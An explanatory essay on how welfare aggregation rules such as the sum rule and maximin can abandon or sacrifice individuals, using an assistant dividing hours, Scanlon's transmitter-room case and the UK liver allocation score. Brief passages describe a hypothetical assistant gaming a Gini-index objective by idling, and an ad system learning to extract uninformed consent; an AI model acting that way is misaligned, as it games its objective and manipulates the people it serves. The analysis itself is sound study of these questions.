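# Maximum, sum and minimum: how an objective that combines people's welfare can sacrifice individuals

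## What an aggregation rule does, and what it means to sacrifice someone

An aggregation rule is a function that takes one number per person, each measuring how well things go for that person, and returns a single number or ranking for the whole group. Any system that shares out something scarce applies such a rule, even if its designers never wrote one down. Examples include triage in an emergency ward, a grid operator choosing whose solar panels to throttle, and a software assistant with several users and not enough time. Economists and philosophers have studied these rules for almost a century, in welfare economics and in social choice theory, which is the study of how people's interests or votes are combined into one decision. Because interests conflict, the outcome that scores best for the group can leave a particular person with nothing, or worse off than before.

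### From welfare numbers to an objective

Each person's welfare is represented by a number, and what that number measures depends on the application. In medical ethics it is often life-years or the probability of survival (*Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, 2026); elsewhere it may be satisfaction, reward or electric power. With n people, each possible outcome gives a list of n numbers, the welfare vector (u₁, …, uₙ). The aggregation rule W turns that vector into one value, W(u₁, …, uₙ), and the system picks the available outcome with the highest value. Machine-learning researchers use the same construction. For example, *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a conference venue as a search for the option that maximises an aggregation function of everyone's utilities, and leaves the choice of function to a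 human facilitator.

Suppose an assistant has 12 hours to divide among three people, Ana, Ben and Cy, whose welfare starts at zero. Each hour raises Ana's welfare by 3 units, Ben's by 2 and Cy's by 1, perhaps because Cy's problem is harder. If they get a, b and c hours, with a + b + c no greater than 12, the welfare vector is (3a, 2b, c). Giving each person four hours produces (12, 8, 4). *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) puts language models in a similar position. One model assigns a series of tasks to smaller models of differing ability, and after each round it receives one score for efficiency and another for fairness.

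Five rules cover most of the ground. The last column applies each of them to the equal split of hours.

| Rule | Formula | At (12, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | W(u) = max(u₁, …, uₙ) | 12 |
| Sum rule | W(u) = u₁ + … + uₙ | 24 |
| Maximin | W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ) | 4 |
| Leximin | Sort each vector from lowest to highest; at the first place where two vectors differ, the higher number wins | sorted list (4, 8, 12) |
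| Threshold count | W(u) = number of people with uᵢ ≥ t | 2, if t = 6 |

Leximin ranks vectors, while the other four rules assign each vector a number. It agrees with maximin except when the worst-off people tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates this with the vectors (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin rates all three equal because the lowest number in each is 1, while leximin ranks each above the one before it.

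All of these rules are welfarist, meaning that the welfare vector is their only input. A serious argument for welfarism, given by Blackorby and Bossert (2004) in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, starts from the idea that an outcome should count as better only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks making gestures that benefit nobody and may harm some people. But welfarist rules leave out promises, entitlements and how people reached their positions, unless the designer has already built these into the welfare numbers.

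### Abandoning a person and sacrificing a person

A system abandons someone when it gives them none of the help it could distribute, because helping others scores higher under the rule. It sacrifices someone when it pushes them below a stated baseline in order to raise others. Suppose the assistant gives Ana eight hours, Ben four and Cy none, which gives the welfare vector (24, 8, 0). Against a baseline of no help, the assistant has abandoned Cy but not sacrificed him, since his welfare would have been zero anyway. Against a baseline of equal hours, the same division sacrifices him, because he loses 4 units so that Ana can gain 12.

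The arithmetic doesn't determine which baseline is right. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the allocation of scarce resources, lists the reference points usually available in engineering: a fallback policy, no or minimal service, or performance when the system fails. The choice matters to Cy. If everyone is owed a minimal service of one hour, leaving him at zero puts him below the baseline. Abandonment also needs a baseline, because someone has to decide what counts as help from the system and what a person already had. Suppose a grid operator refuses all of a household's solar output. If the baseline is no connection, the household has received no grid access, but if the baseline is what its panels could produce, the operator has taken all of it.

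The rules in the table cannot capture this difference. Suppose Cy had begun with 4 units and the assistant had taken them from him to reach the same final vector, (24, 8, 0). All five rules would rate that outcome the same as if Cy had merely gone unhelped. A designer who objects more to taking than to withholding has to express that in a constraint on the system or in the way the system measures welfare.

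A large gain to others does not cancel a sacrifice either. In the 1930s the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement whenever the gainers could compensate the losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that the test is unnecessary if the gainers do compensate the losers, since everybody then gains, and that without compensation the losers are still worse off.

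### Four conditions on a rule

Social choice theorists compare rules by asking which general conditions each one satisfies. Four of them bear directly on who can lose.

**Pareto.** If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the rule must rank it higher. This is the weak form, and the strong form also covers cases where at least one person gains and nobody loses. Familiar measures violate this requirement, even though it sounds obvious. Hall and colleagues give an example with two people, in which lower costs are better. One outcome costs them 1 and 2, and the other costs them 3 each. Both people do better in the first outcome, but its Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6, compared with 0 for the second. A system that minimises the Gini index therefore chooses the second outcome, which is worse for both.

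Maximax and maximin satisfy the weak form and fail the strong one. If Ana stays at 5 while Ben rises from 6 to 9, the minimum is still 5, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. A plain threshold count fails even the weak form, because with the threshold at 10, raising two people from 1 to 9 leaves the count at zero. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* avoids this by letting one fixed person's welfare break ties, which privileges that person over everyone else. The Pareto condition offers little protection against sacrifice. If Ana goes from 5 to 20 and Ben from 5 to 4, it does not rank the two outcomes, because neither is better for both people.

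**Anonymity** means that swapping the names on the welfare numbers must not change the ranking, so Ana at 8 with Ben at 2 is exactly as good as Ana at 2 with Ben at 8. This excludes dictatorship, a rule that follows one named person's welfare regardless of everyone else's. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that an AI system may affect some people far more than others, and that those people may deserve more consideration. The legal duty of impartiality is looser. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains that a trustee with several beneficiaries may treat them unequally, as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism influences how the trustee balances their interests.

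Anonymity also gives Cy only limited protection. It stops a rule from favouring Ana for who she is, but the rule can still favour her because an hour yields three units when she gets it and one when Cy does.

**Separability.** People whom a decision does not affect should not influence it. Testing this takes at least three people, because strong Pareto already guarantees separability with two, so we add a bystander, Cy, to the conflict between Ana and Ben. One outcome gives Ana and Ben 4 each, the other gives Ana 6 and Ben 3, and Cy's welfare is the same in both. If Cy is at 10, maximin prefers the equal outcome, since 4 is greater than 3. If Cy is at 1, the minimum is 1 in both outcomes and maximin is indifferent. Maximax also depends on Cy's welfare, since it is indifferent when he is at 10 and prefers the unequal outcome when he is at 1. The sum rule picks the unequal outcome and leximin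 the equal one, whatever Cy's welfare is.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, thought it unreasonable for an unconcerned person's welfare to sway the result. Not everyone accepts that. An egalitarian who minds how people stand relative to one another has a reason to look at Cy's level before deciding between the other two, and no separable rule can express that reason.

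**The Pigou-Dalton transfer condition.** Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, in equal amounts and without reversing their order, should count as an improvement. The weak version requires only that it never count as a loss. Suppose two people have welfare 10 and 2, and a transfer of 2 units leaves them at 8 and 4. This is an improvement under both maximin and leximin, since the minimum rises from 2 to 4. The sum stays at 12, so the sum rule is indifferent and, as Adachi and colleagues note, meets only the weak version. Maximax violates both versions because the maximum falls from 10 to 8. A threshold count can rise or fall depending on where the line is set. With the line at 3, the transfer raises the number of people above it from one to two, and with the line at 9, it lowers the number from one to zero.

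The Pigou-Dalton condition concerns transfers of welfare, but the assistant transfers hours. Moving an hour from Ana to Cy lowers her welfare by 3 units and raises his by 1. Because this is not an even transfer, the condition does not apply, and a designer who accepts it still has to decide how much of Ana's welfare to give up for each unit Cy gains.

### Which comparisons between people each rule needs

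Every rule in the table requires welfare to be comparable between people, but the kind of comparison differs. Maximax, maximin and leximin compare levels of welfare, so they require only a ranking of who is better off than whom. The sum rule compares gains and losses, so it requires information about whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss, but not about which of them is better off overall. A threshold count requires only each person's position relative to the line.

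The sum rule and maximin depend on different information about welfare, as two outcomes for two people, (5, 5) and (8, 1), show. Both rules prefer the first outcome. Squaring every number preserves all comparisons of level and gives (25, 25) and (64, 1). Maximin still prefers the first, but the sums are now 50 and 65, so the sum rule switches to the second. Adding 10 to the second person's original welfare in both outcomes preserves every gain and loss and gives (5, 15) and (8, 11). The sum rule still prefers the first, 20 to 19, but maximin switches to the second because its minimum is 8 rather than 5. A designer who measures levels well but differences badly therefore should not add welfare numbers, and one who knows differences but not levels cannot identify the worst-off person, as maximin requires.

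If we refuse all comparisons between people's welfare, the only continuous rules that satisfy even weak Pareto are dictatorships. Blackorby and Bossert set out this result, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. The Nash product avoids dictatorship by multiplying people's welfare gains over a fixed benchmark outcome. Rescaling one person's gains multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

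Whether people's welfare can legitimately be compared depends on what welfare means. If it is felt pleasure, which only the person feeling it can observe, comparisons between people are hard to defend. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one could put everyone's best and worst outcomes on a common scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this equates a modest person content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar. Measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, raise fewer such difficulties. The example of Ana, Ben and Cy avoids the problem by assuming that a unit is worth the same to each of them and that zero is the same level for all three.

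Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, argue that engineers who add up costs take full comparability for granted, and they connect this habit to disproportionately long waits for ride-hailing in remote areas and to worsening energy poverty. Hall and colleagues consider a grid that cannot accept all the solar power its users generate, where who bears the cuts depends on what the operator knows about the users. If a lost unit of power hurts every user equally, the operator can add up the losses and minimise the total. If the operator can tell only who is hit hardest, it should minimise the largest loss, which equalises the cuts. If the users' sensitivities differ and the operator cannot verify them, it should maximise the Nash product, which multiplies together users' gains relative to total refusal of their power, so that no user loses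 everything.

### A rule is also an incentive

So far we have used rules only to rank outcomes that someone else has listed. A system that optimises a rule searches all the outcomes within its reach for the one that scores highest, including outcomes its designer never pictured. Suppose the assistant had instructions to minimise the Gini index of the three people's welfare. Giving each person four hours produces welfare of (12, 8, 4). The assistant can reduce the index to zero by giving Ana 20 minutes, Ben 30 and Cy 60, so that everyone has exactly one unit, and then sitting idle for the remaining ten hours and ten minutes. Although the instructions didn't ask for it, all three are worse off than they would be with four hours each.

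Deployed software can go wrong in the same way. Benthall and Shekman observe that a system trained to maximise total clicks on advertisements can learn to present an interface that draws uninformed consent from its users, even if no designer intended it. Learning the objective from people instead of writing it by hand does not remove the difficulty. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that if a learned objective still ranks all outcomes in one complete order, it has the same conflicts between ethical principles as a hand-written one. Those conflicts may also be harder to find. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call the choice of an aggregation procedure "a normative decision in its own right", and warn that training can hide that decision inside a model, where nobody has to defend it.

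## Counting the best-off person or the total

Suppose a person's gain from an hour doesn't depend on how many hours they have already had. An assistant that maximises either the best-off person's welfare or the total then spends all 12 hours on Ana and none on Ben or Cy, ending at (36, 0, 0).

Maximax and the sum rule both give Ana all twelve hours, but for different reasons. Twelve hours would take Ana to 36, Ben to 24 and Cy to 12, so maximax gives them all to Ana because only she can reach 36. Under the sum rule, the assistant compares how much each transfer of an hour changes the total. Starting from the equal split, which totals 24, moving an hour from Cy to Ana loses 1 unit and gains 3, and moving an hour from Ben to Ana loses 2 and gains 3. These amounts never change, so each transfer raises the total until Ben and Cy have no hours left.

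Hardly anyone defends maximax as a principle for distributing help, since it ranks (11, 0, 0) above (10, 10, 10). Its uses are mostly narrow, such as in group recommenders that follow the "most pleasure" rule and choose the option with the highest rating from any one member. The sum rule has serious defenders and has long been used in public policy, so most of what follows is about it.

### Corner solutions

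In economics, a corner solution is an optimum in which at least one person receives nothing. Whether the sum rule produces one depends on how welfare responds to help.

Now suppose each hour does less good than the one before, and a person's welfare is their rate times the square root of their hours, which gives 3√a for Ana, 2√b for Ben and √c for Cy. The total is highest when a little extra time would add the same welfare for each person, because otherwise the assistant could raise the total by moving time from one person to another. Extra time adds 3/(2√a) welfare per hour for Ana, 2/(2√b) for Ben and 1/(2√c) for Cy. These are equal when √a, √b and √c are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the hours are in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. Out of 12 hours, Ana gets about 7.7, Ben 3.4 and Cy 0.9.

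Their welfare is then roughly (8.3, 3.7, 0.9), a total of 13.0. Four hours each would have given (6, 4, 2), a total of 12. Everyone gets some help, but compared with the equal split, the assistant has sacrificed Ben and Cy for Ana's extra 2.3 units. Maximax still gives Ana all 12 hours, for (10.4, 0, 0), because neither Ben nor Cy could reach 10.4 even with all 12.

The square root is the case p = 1/2 of a family in which each person's welfare is their rate times h^p, where h is their hours. When p is below 1, the sum rule assigns hours in proportion to each person's rate raised to the power 1/(1 − p).

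| Power p | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 h 43 min | 3 h 26 min | 51 min |
| 0.7 | 9 h 21 min | 2 h 25 min | 14 min |
| 0.9 | 11 h 48 min | 12 min | 0.7 seconds |
| 1 or more | 12 h | none | none |

At p = 0.9 returns still diminish and Cy formally receives something, though 0.7 seconds is abandonment in all but name.

The bottom row holds for any pattern of constant or increasing returns. If two people both receive time and some is shifted between them, their combined welfare plotted against the amount shifted is a straight line or a curve that bends upward. Either shape is highest at an end of the range, where one of the two has no time. Repeating this for each remaining pair leaves one person with all the hours. With constant returns and equal rates, every division of the hours gives the same total, so giving them all to one person is one optimum among many. With increasing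 returns, giving one person all the hours maximizes the total even when the people are identical. If welfare is the square of the hours, two people with six hours each total 72, while giving one of them all 12 totals 144.

Even with diminishing returns, maximizing the total can leave someone with no help. With the square root, Cy always gets some time, because the slope of his welfare at zero hours is infinite. If welfare is instead the rate times ln(1 + hours), Cy's welfare never rises faster than 1 unit per hour. An assistant with three hours to share would then give Ana two, Ben one and Cy none. Cy gets help only if the assistant has more than three hours.

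So Cy's protection depends on the shape of a curve and the size of the budget, not on how badly off he is, because the sum rule compares gains in welfare and ignores levels. The traditional egalitarian case for the sum, that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, works when people turn money into welfare in the same way. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen considered someone whose disability halves the welfare he gets from any income. The sum rule gives him less income than an able-bodied person, although he would be worse off even with the same amount.

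### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The main argument for adding people's utilities, despite results like these, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He published it in 1955, when economists had largely given up on doing so.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that by the 1930s many economists took a utility number to express only the order of a person's preferences. On that view, any numbers that keep the same order represent those preferences equally well, but changing the numbers can reverse which total is larger, as squaring did for (5, 5) and (8, 1).

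John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern narrowed this freedom in 1944 by looking at choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss between a better and a worse one, the guaranteed outcome lies halfway between them on that person's scale. If a person's choices satisfy the two men's conditions of rationality, those choices fix an expected-utility scale except for its zero point and the size of its unit. This makes gains and losses comparable within one life, but Fleurbaey and colleagues stress that it does not make them comparable between lives.

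Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the group must also prefer one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, every weight is positive.

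A coin toss shows why the premises lead to adding utilities. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between (4, 0) and (0, 4) for Ana and Ben, and the alternative is a certain (2, 2). Ana and Ben each expect 2 from the toss, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise the two options are equally good for the group. By the second premise, the group value of the toss is the average of the group values of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are equal by anonymity. Therefore (4, 0) is exactly as good as (2, 2), and inequality in these numbers makes no difference to the group value. The general proof uses the same reasoning without anonymity. It shows that the group value can depend only on individual utilities, and that the dependence has to be linear because group value and individual utilities are both averaged over chances.

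The result is strong because its premises don't assume that welfare should be added up. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and critics usually reject the one about the coin toss, either because tossing a coin seems fairer than giving Ana the 4 or because the toss is certain to produce an unequal outcome.

The three premises don't establish the sum rule, because the theorem yields some weighted sum without fixing the weights. Weighting everyone equally doesn't settle the matter, since each person's unit of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves every ranking the same, so equal weights mean something only after somebody has decided how large her unit is compared with Ben's.

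Harsanyi had tried to supply the missing comparison in 1953. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances. The equal chances give everyone's welfare equal weight, but the observer must already know how being Ana, with Ana's tastes, compares with being Ben, with Ben's.

Another gap is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from choices under risk, may not measure welfare. A cautious person and a bold one might enjoy a windfall equally and still have differently shaped utility curves. If utility differs from welfare, adding utilities need not amount to adding welfare, and the theorem supports a different conclusion from the one most utilitarians want.

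### The man in the transmitter room

Even if the scales are right and the units comparable, maximizing the sum can permit something many people find unacceptable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the standard example in 1998. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

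If an hour of shocks lowers Jones's welfare by a million units and missing 15 minutes lowers each viewer's by one, the sum rule requires an immediate rescue when there are fewer than a million viewers and a delay when there are more. Different numbers would change the threshold, but there would always be one, because even a tiny benefit to each person adds up to more than any finite loss if enough people receive it. Diminishing returns don't protect Jones, because each viewer receives the benefit only once.

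Scanlon answers that the rescuers should free Jones at once, however large the audience. He compares complaints one person at a time instead of adding the viewers' complaints together, and Jones's objection to an hour of agony is far stronger than any viewer's objection to missing part of a match. John Rawls made a related objection earlier. As Fleurbaey and colleagues summarise it, utilitarianism breaches Kant's maxim that people are ends in themselves and not just means to the social good.

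One reply from defenders of the sum is that the example leaves out other harms. People would be horrified to learn that a station had let a technician suffer for the sake of a broadcast, and a policy of doing so would make such jobs worse. That is true, and it raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh the technician's suffering, perhaps by a lot, but Scanlon can stipulate that nobody finds out.

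A second reply is that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. Nobody can picture a hundred million disappointments, which may be why they don't seem to add up to much. People also accept this kind of trade elsewhere. Societies set speed limits high enough to save millions of drivers a few minutes each, even though some drivers die as a result. If each of the hundred million viewers had an equal chance of being the person in the transmitter room, each would face an expected loss of a hundredth of a unit for a gain of one unit, and all would do well to agree to wait. But the driving comparison is weaker than it looks, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience, while the risk of the transmitter room falls on the few people who work there.

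The most damaging reply to siding with Jones at any audience size uses a series of small steps. An hour of agony for one person seems less bad than an hour of very slightly milder agony for ten. That in turn seems less bad than an hour of still milder pain for a hundred, and so on down to an irritation. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then a huge number of irritations is worse than the agony. Anyone who still sides with Jones must reject one of the steps or deny transitivity, and both are hard to accept. But the number of people grows tenfold at every step, so after a dozen steps the argument needs more people than have ever lived. It supports the claim that some number of viewers would outweigh Jones, but we can learn very little from it about whether a real World Cup audience does.

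If we never add up different people's welfare, saving five lives seems no better than saving one. Scanlon himself lets the number of people on each side decide between equally serious claims.

### Scales as hidden weights

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Under the sum rule, it would receive everything. Ana becomes a mild utility monster if her rate rises from 3 to 30 and returns follow the square root. The sum rule then divides the hours among Ana, Ben and Cy in the ratio 900 : 4 : 1, which leaves Ben with about three minutes and Cy with 48 seconds.

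The rate may have risen because Ana really gets ten times as much from an hour, or because she started reporting her welfare in units a tenth the size. The sum rule gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the reported number. A utilitarian can accept that result in the first case and say that a being with such capacities would deserve the hours. Nobody wants a change of units to affect who gets the hours, so any system that collects people's ratings instead of measuring their welfare directly has to guard against it. Reward models that average many people's preferences into one training objective have the same problem.

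A natural precaution is to put everyone's welfare on a common scale before adding. Range normalisation sets each person's worst available outcome to 0 and best to 1. With constant returns, Ana's welfare runs from 0 to 36, Ben's from 0 to 24 and Cy's from 0 to 12, so each person's normalised welfare is their hours divided by 12. Every full division of the 12 hours then totals 1, so maximising the sum no longer favours giving Ana everything over any other full division. With square-root returns, the normalised sum is highest when each person gets four hours.

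Dividing each person's welfare by their range makes a unit of Cy's welfare count three times as much as a unit of Ana's, and the result looks fair because of this weighting. If the original units were comparable, as the example assumes, normalising discards true information about who benefits most. Otherwise, it compares people's welfare by convention because there is no known fact to rely on. In both cases, choosing the scale also sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

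Range normalisation also depends heavily on each person's extremes. Suppose Ben rates ordinary options between 0 and 10 but one catastrophe at −1,000. After rescaling to a 0–1 range, the difference between his best and worst ordinary options is about 0.01. He therefore has almost no influence over the choice between ordinary options, even if the catastrophe is never likely to be chosen.

Variance normalisation uses each person's numbers for all the options. It shifts and rescales them so that their average is 0 and their variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended it as giving each party an equal say. Thomas Cederborg, who examines proposals for AI systems that would act on the combined wishes of humanity, objects that a person with one extreme preference can dominate the sum of these normalised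 numbers.

Suppose there are 100 options, and five people all like the same 50 and dislike the other 50. After normalisation, each of them gives +1 to a liked option and −1 to a disliked one. Dora is indifferent between 99 of the options and wants only the remaining one, which the other five dislike because it hurts them. Because her numbers are almost all identical, bringing her variance up to 1 requires a very large score for the single exception. She gives that option 9.95 and every other option −0.10.

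Dora's option therefore totals 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, while an option that all five others like totals 5 − 0.10 = 4.90. The assistant chooses Dora's option, sacrificing five people to please her. A sixth opponent would have stopped her, but the number of people she can outweigh grows with the number of options, and is roughly half its square root. With 10,000 options she outweighs 50 people, and with a million she outweighs 500. She would therefore have great influence over a system that can bring about a vast range of outcomes.

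Because normalising removes intensity, a faint wish for that one option would work as well as an obsession, provided she cared about nothing else. Anyone who understood the procedure could pretend to have such preferences. Range normalisation would have stopped her, since her option would gain 1 from her and lose 1 for each opponent, but it leaves people like Ben with no effective say. Each method treats people equally in one statistical respect, and someone with unusually shaped preferences gains or loses by it.

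### Livers and life-years in the United Kingdom

Medicine seems to avoid the problem of scales, because a day of life is the same length for everyone. Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has used predicted days of life to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. A liver usually goes whole to one patient, so nearly every offer is a corner solution under any rule. The rule determines which patients are repeatedly passed over.

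Before 2018 the system offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Planners then simulated three ways of ranking patients nationally: by need, by how long they would survive after a transplant, and by net life-years gained. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by life-years gained reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised the life-years of the whole population. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives both as aims of the resulting scheme.

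To calculate a patient's Transplant Benefit Score, one statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive over the next five years with the liver on offer, and another predicts how long they would survive over the same period on the waiting list. The score is the first prediction minus the second, and a compatible liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. For a single liver, this is the sum rule with welfare measured in days lived within five years.

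Only some livers are offered through the score. Super-urgent patients and several smaller groups come first, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* sets out, and centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that 68 per cent of livers from brain-dead donors were offered through the score in the scheme's first two years.

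They also found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly after the change, that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. The early gain was real, but later figures show that part of it has been lost. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This was 10 to 11 per cent in the three years before the scheme, fell to 6 per cent in 2018/19, rose to 12 per cent in the first year of the pandemic and was 8 per cent in 2023/24. The two-year share was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has ranged from 9 to 14 per cent since. A comparison of before and after cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of the pandemic or changes in the supply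 of livers.

### Why older patients score higher

The dispute has centred on age. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, called for more transparency about the scores. The following year, critics of the scheme modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, using patient records supplemented with synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups had a median of 56 on the standard British scale of illness severity. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a severity above 60.

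The two predictions behind the score show where the gap arises.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |

The groups differ by 26 days after a transplant and by 598 days without one, so about 96 per cent of the gap comes from the prediction that older patients will die sooner if they keep waiting.

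If a typical older patient and a typical younger patient both need the same liver, the sum of their survival times favours the older patient, and so does maximin, which maximises the shorter of the two times. If the older patient gets the liver, that patient survives 1,599 days and the younger one 861, a total of 2,460. If the younger patient gets it, that patient survives 1,573 days and the older one 263, a total of 1,836. With these inputs, then, adding up benefits does not by itself explain why the older patient is chosen. The score subtracts survival without a transplant from survival with one, but since survival with a transplant hardly varies between the groups, in practice it ranks them by how soon their members would die without one.

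Survival after a transplant looks similar in the two groups because it is counted only up to five years, or 1,826 days. Both groups come close to that limit, and the decades a 35-year-old might live beyond it are not counted. The older patient leads by 624 days within the first five years. If survival were counted over a whole lifetime, the total would favour the younger patient if a transplant added at least 1.7 years more to their life after the first five years than to the older patient's. Many younger recipients would probably gain that much, although some would have survived past five years without a transplant, which reduces what they gain from one. Maximin applied to remaining survival would still choose the older patient.

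On these medians, the preference for older patients comes from the predictions about waiting, and adding up alone does not explain it. The short window stops the longer lives of younger recipients from offsetting the preference. A lifetime sum would probably sacrifice older patients instead.

The predictions about waiting are also the least reliable part of the score. According to the methods paper that NHS Blood and Transplant prepared in November 2021, few patients are still waiting after two years, so there is little data for the last three years of the window. The sickest patients also tended to get transplants and drop out of the waiting-list data, which can make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this with weights, but the weighting produced wide margins of error. If the models overestimate how long younger patients can survive while waiting, the score will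 underestimate how much a transplant would help them.

Still, as livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages, and a defender of the scheme can reasonably count that as a success.

### Revising the score

Patients with liver cancer lost out in a different way. The scheme's monitoring committee noticed early on that few livers were going to them, and NHS Blood and Transplant tested revisions to the scheme on 1,194 registrations and 559 donors from 2018/19. Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of that waiting list.

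| Allocation | Deaths, or removals because the patient got worse | Donors for whom a cancer patient came first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 61 | 12% | not given |
| 2018 score, simulated | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Version with the most patient-years | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Recommended revision | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The version with the highest total put a cancer patient first for only 3 per cent of donors. The working group rejected it and every other version below 10 per cent because it judged that they gave cancer patients too little priority. It also rejected versions that gave them more than their share of the list. In effect, it put limits on maximising the total. The version it recommended has about 200 fewer patient-years than the 2018 score, a drop of 5 per cent. The drop reflects both fairness to cancer patients and the group's decision to replace the old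 survival curves, which it distrusted, with curves built from published research.

The revision shifted livers further towards older people, mainly because liver cancer patients tend to be older. Of the 96 patients aged 17 to 29, 49 actually received one of these livers, compared with 37 in the simulation of the recommended version. Among the 379 patients aged 60 to 69, the number rose from 208 in reality to 240 in the simulation. Updated estimates went live in October 2022. In May 2023 the organisation also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

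PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, argues that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people, and asks for quality of life to count. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill by the second year to work or do much beyond napping on the sofa. Adding up days of survival avoids the problem of incomparable scales, but it leaves out most of welfare. It treats a day spent that ill as equal to a day in good health, so a transplant scores little benefit for someone whom the disease disables without killing quickly.

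According to PSC Support's account of a draft in September 2025, an official review has since recommended that the score instead be based on need and include quality of life, that age no longer be used as an unadjusted variable, and that patients have a way to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had called the algorithm's output implausible, would lead the review's implementation with Lisa Mumford.

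## Counting the worst-off person first

An assistant that follows maximin looks only at the lowest of the three welfare numbers. While Cy is behind, it can raise that number only by giving him more time, and it can take the time from Ana and Ben as long as they stay ahead of him. It stops when all three are level, because giving one of them an extra minute would mean taking it from another, whose welfare would then be the lowest.

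With constant returns, this happens when 3a = 2b = c. If w is the shared level of welfare, the three need w/3, w/2 and w hours, which add up to 11w/6. Setting this equal to 12 gives w = 72/11, or about 6.5. Ana gets about 2.2 hours, Ben 3.3 and Cy 6.5. Total welfare is about 19.6, compared with 36 under the sum rule and 24 when everyone gets four hours.

Maximin gives the most hours to the person who gains least from each one. Compared with equal hours, the assistant sacrifices Ana, whose welfare falls from 12 to 6.5, and Ben, whose welfare falls from 8 to 6.5, to raise Cy's from 4 to 6.5. Diminishing returns softened the sum rule, but they make maximin harder on Ana. With square-root returns, equal welfare requires hours in the ratio 4:9:36, so Ana gets 59 minutes and Cy gets almost nine hours. Each person's welfare is then about 3.0, for a total of 8.9, compared with 13.0 under the sum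 rule.

### The price of a small gain

Suppose Cy's welfare is 1 and a thousand other people are at 100 each. One option raises Cy to 1.01 and lowers everyone else to 1.02. The others lose almost 99,000 units in total and Cy gains a hundredth of a unit, yet maximin ranks this option above leaving everyone as they were. The ranking would hold however much the others lost, as long as each of them stayed above 1, because the minimum would still have risen.

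Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, find such absolute priority implausible and the sum rule no better. They prove that a rule that avoids both extremes must violate some other condition that is hard to deny.

Changing the units of one person's welfare has opposite effects under maximin and the sum rule. If Ana reported her welfare in units a tenth the size, she would seem far ahead of the others, and her time would shrink from 2 hours 11 minutes to about 16 minutes. People who understand the rule therefore have a reason to look badly off.

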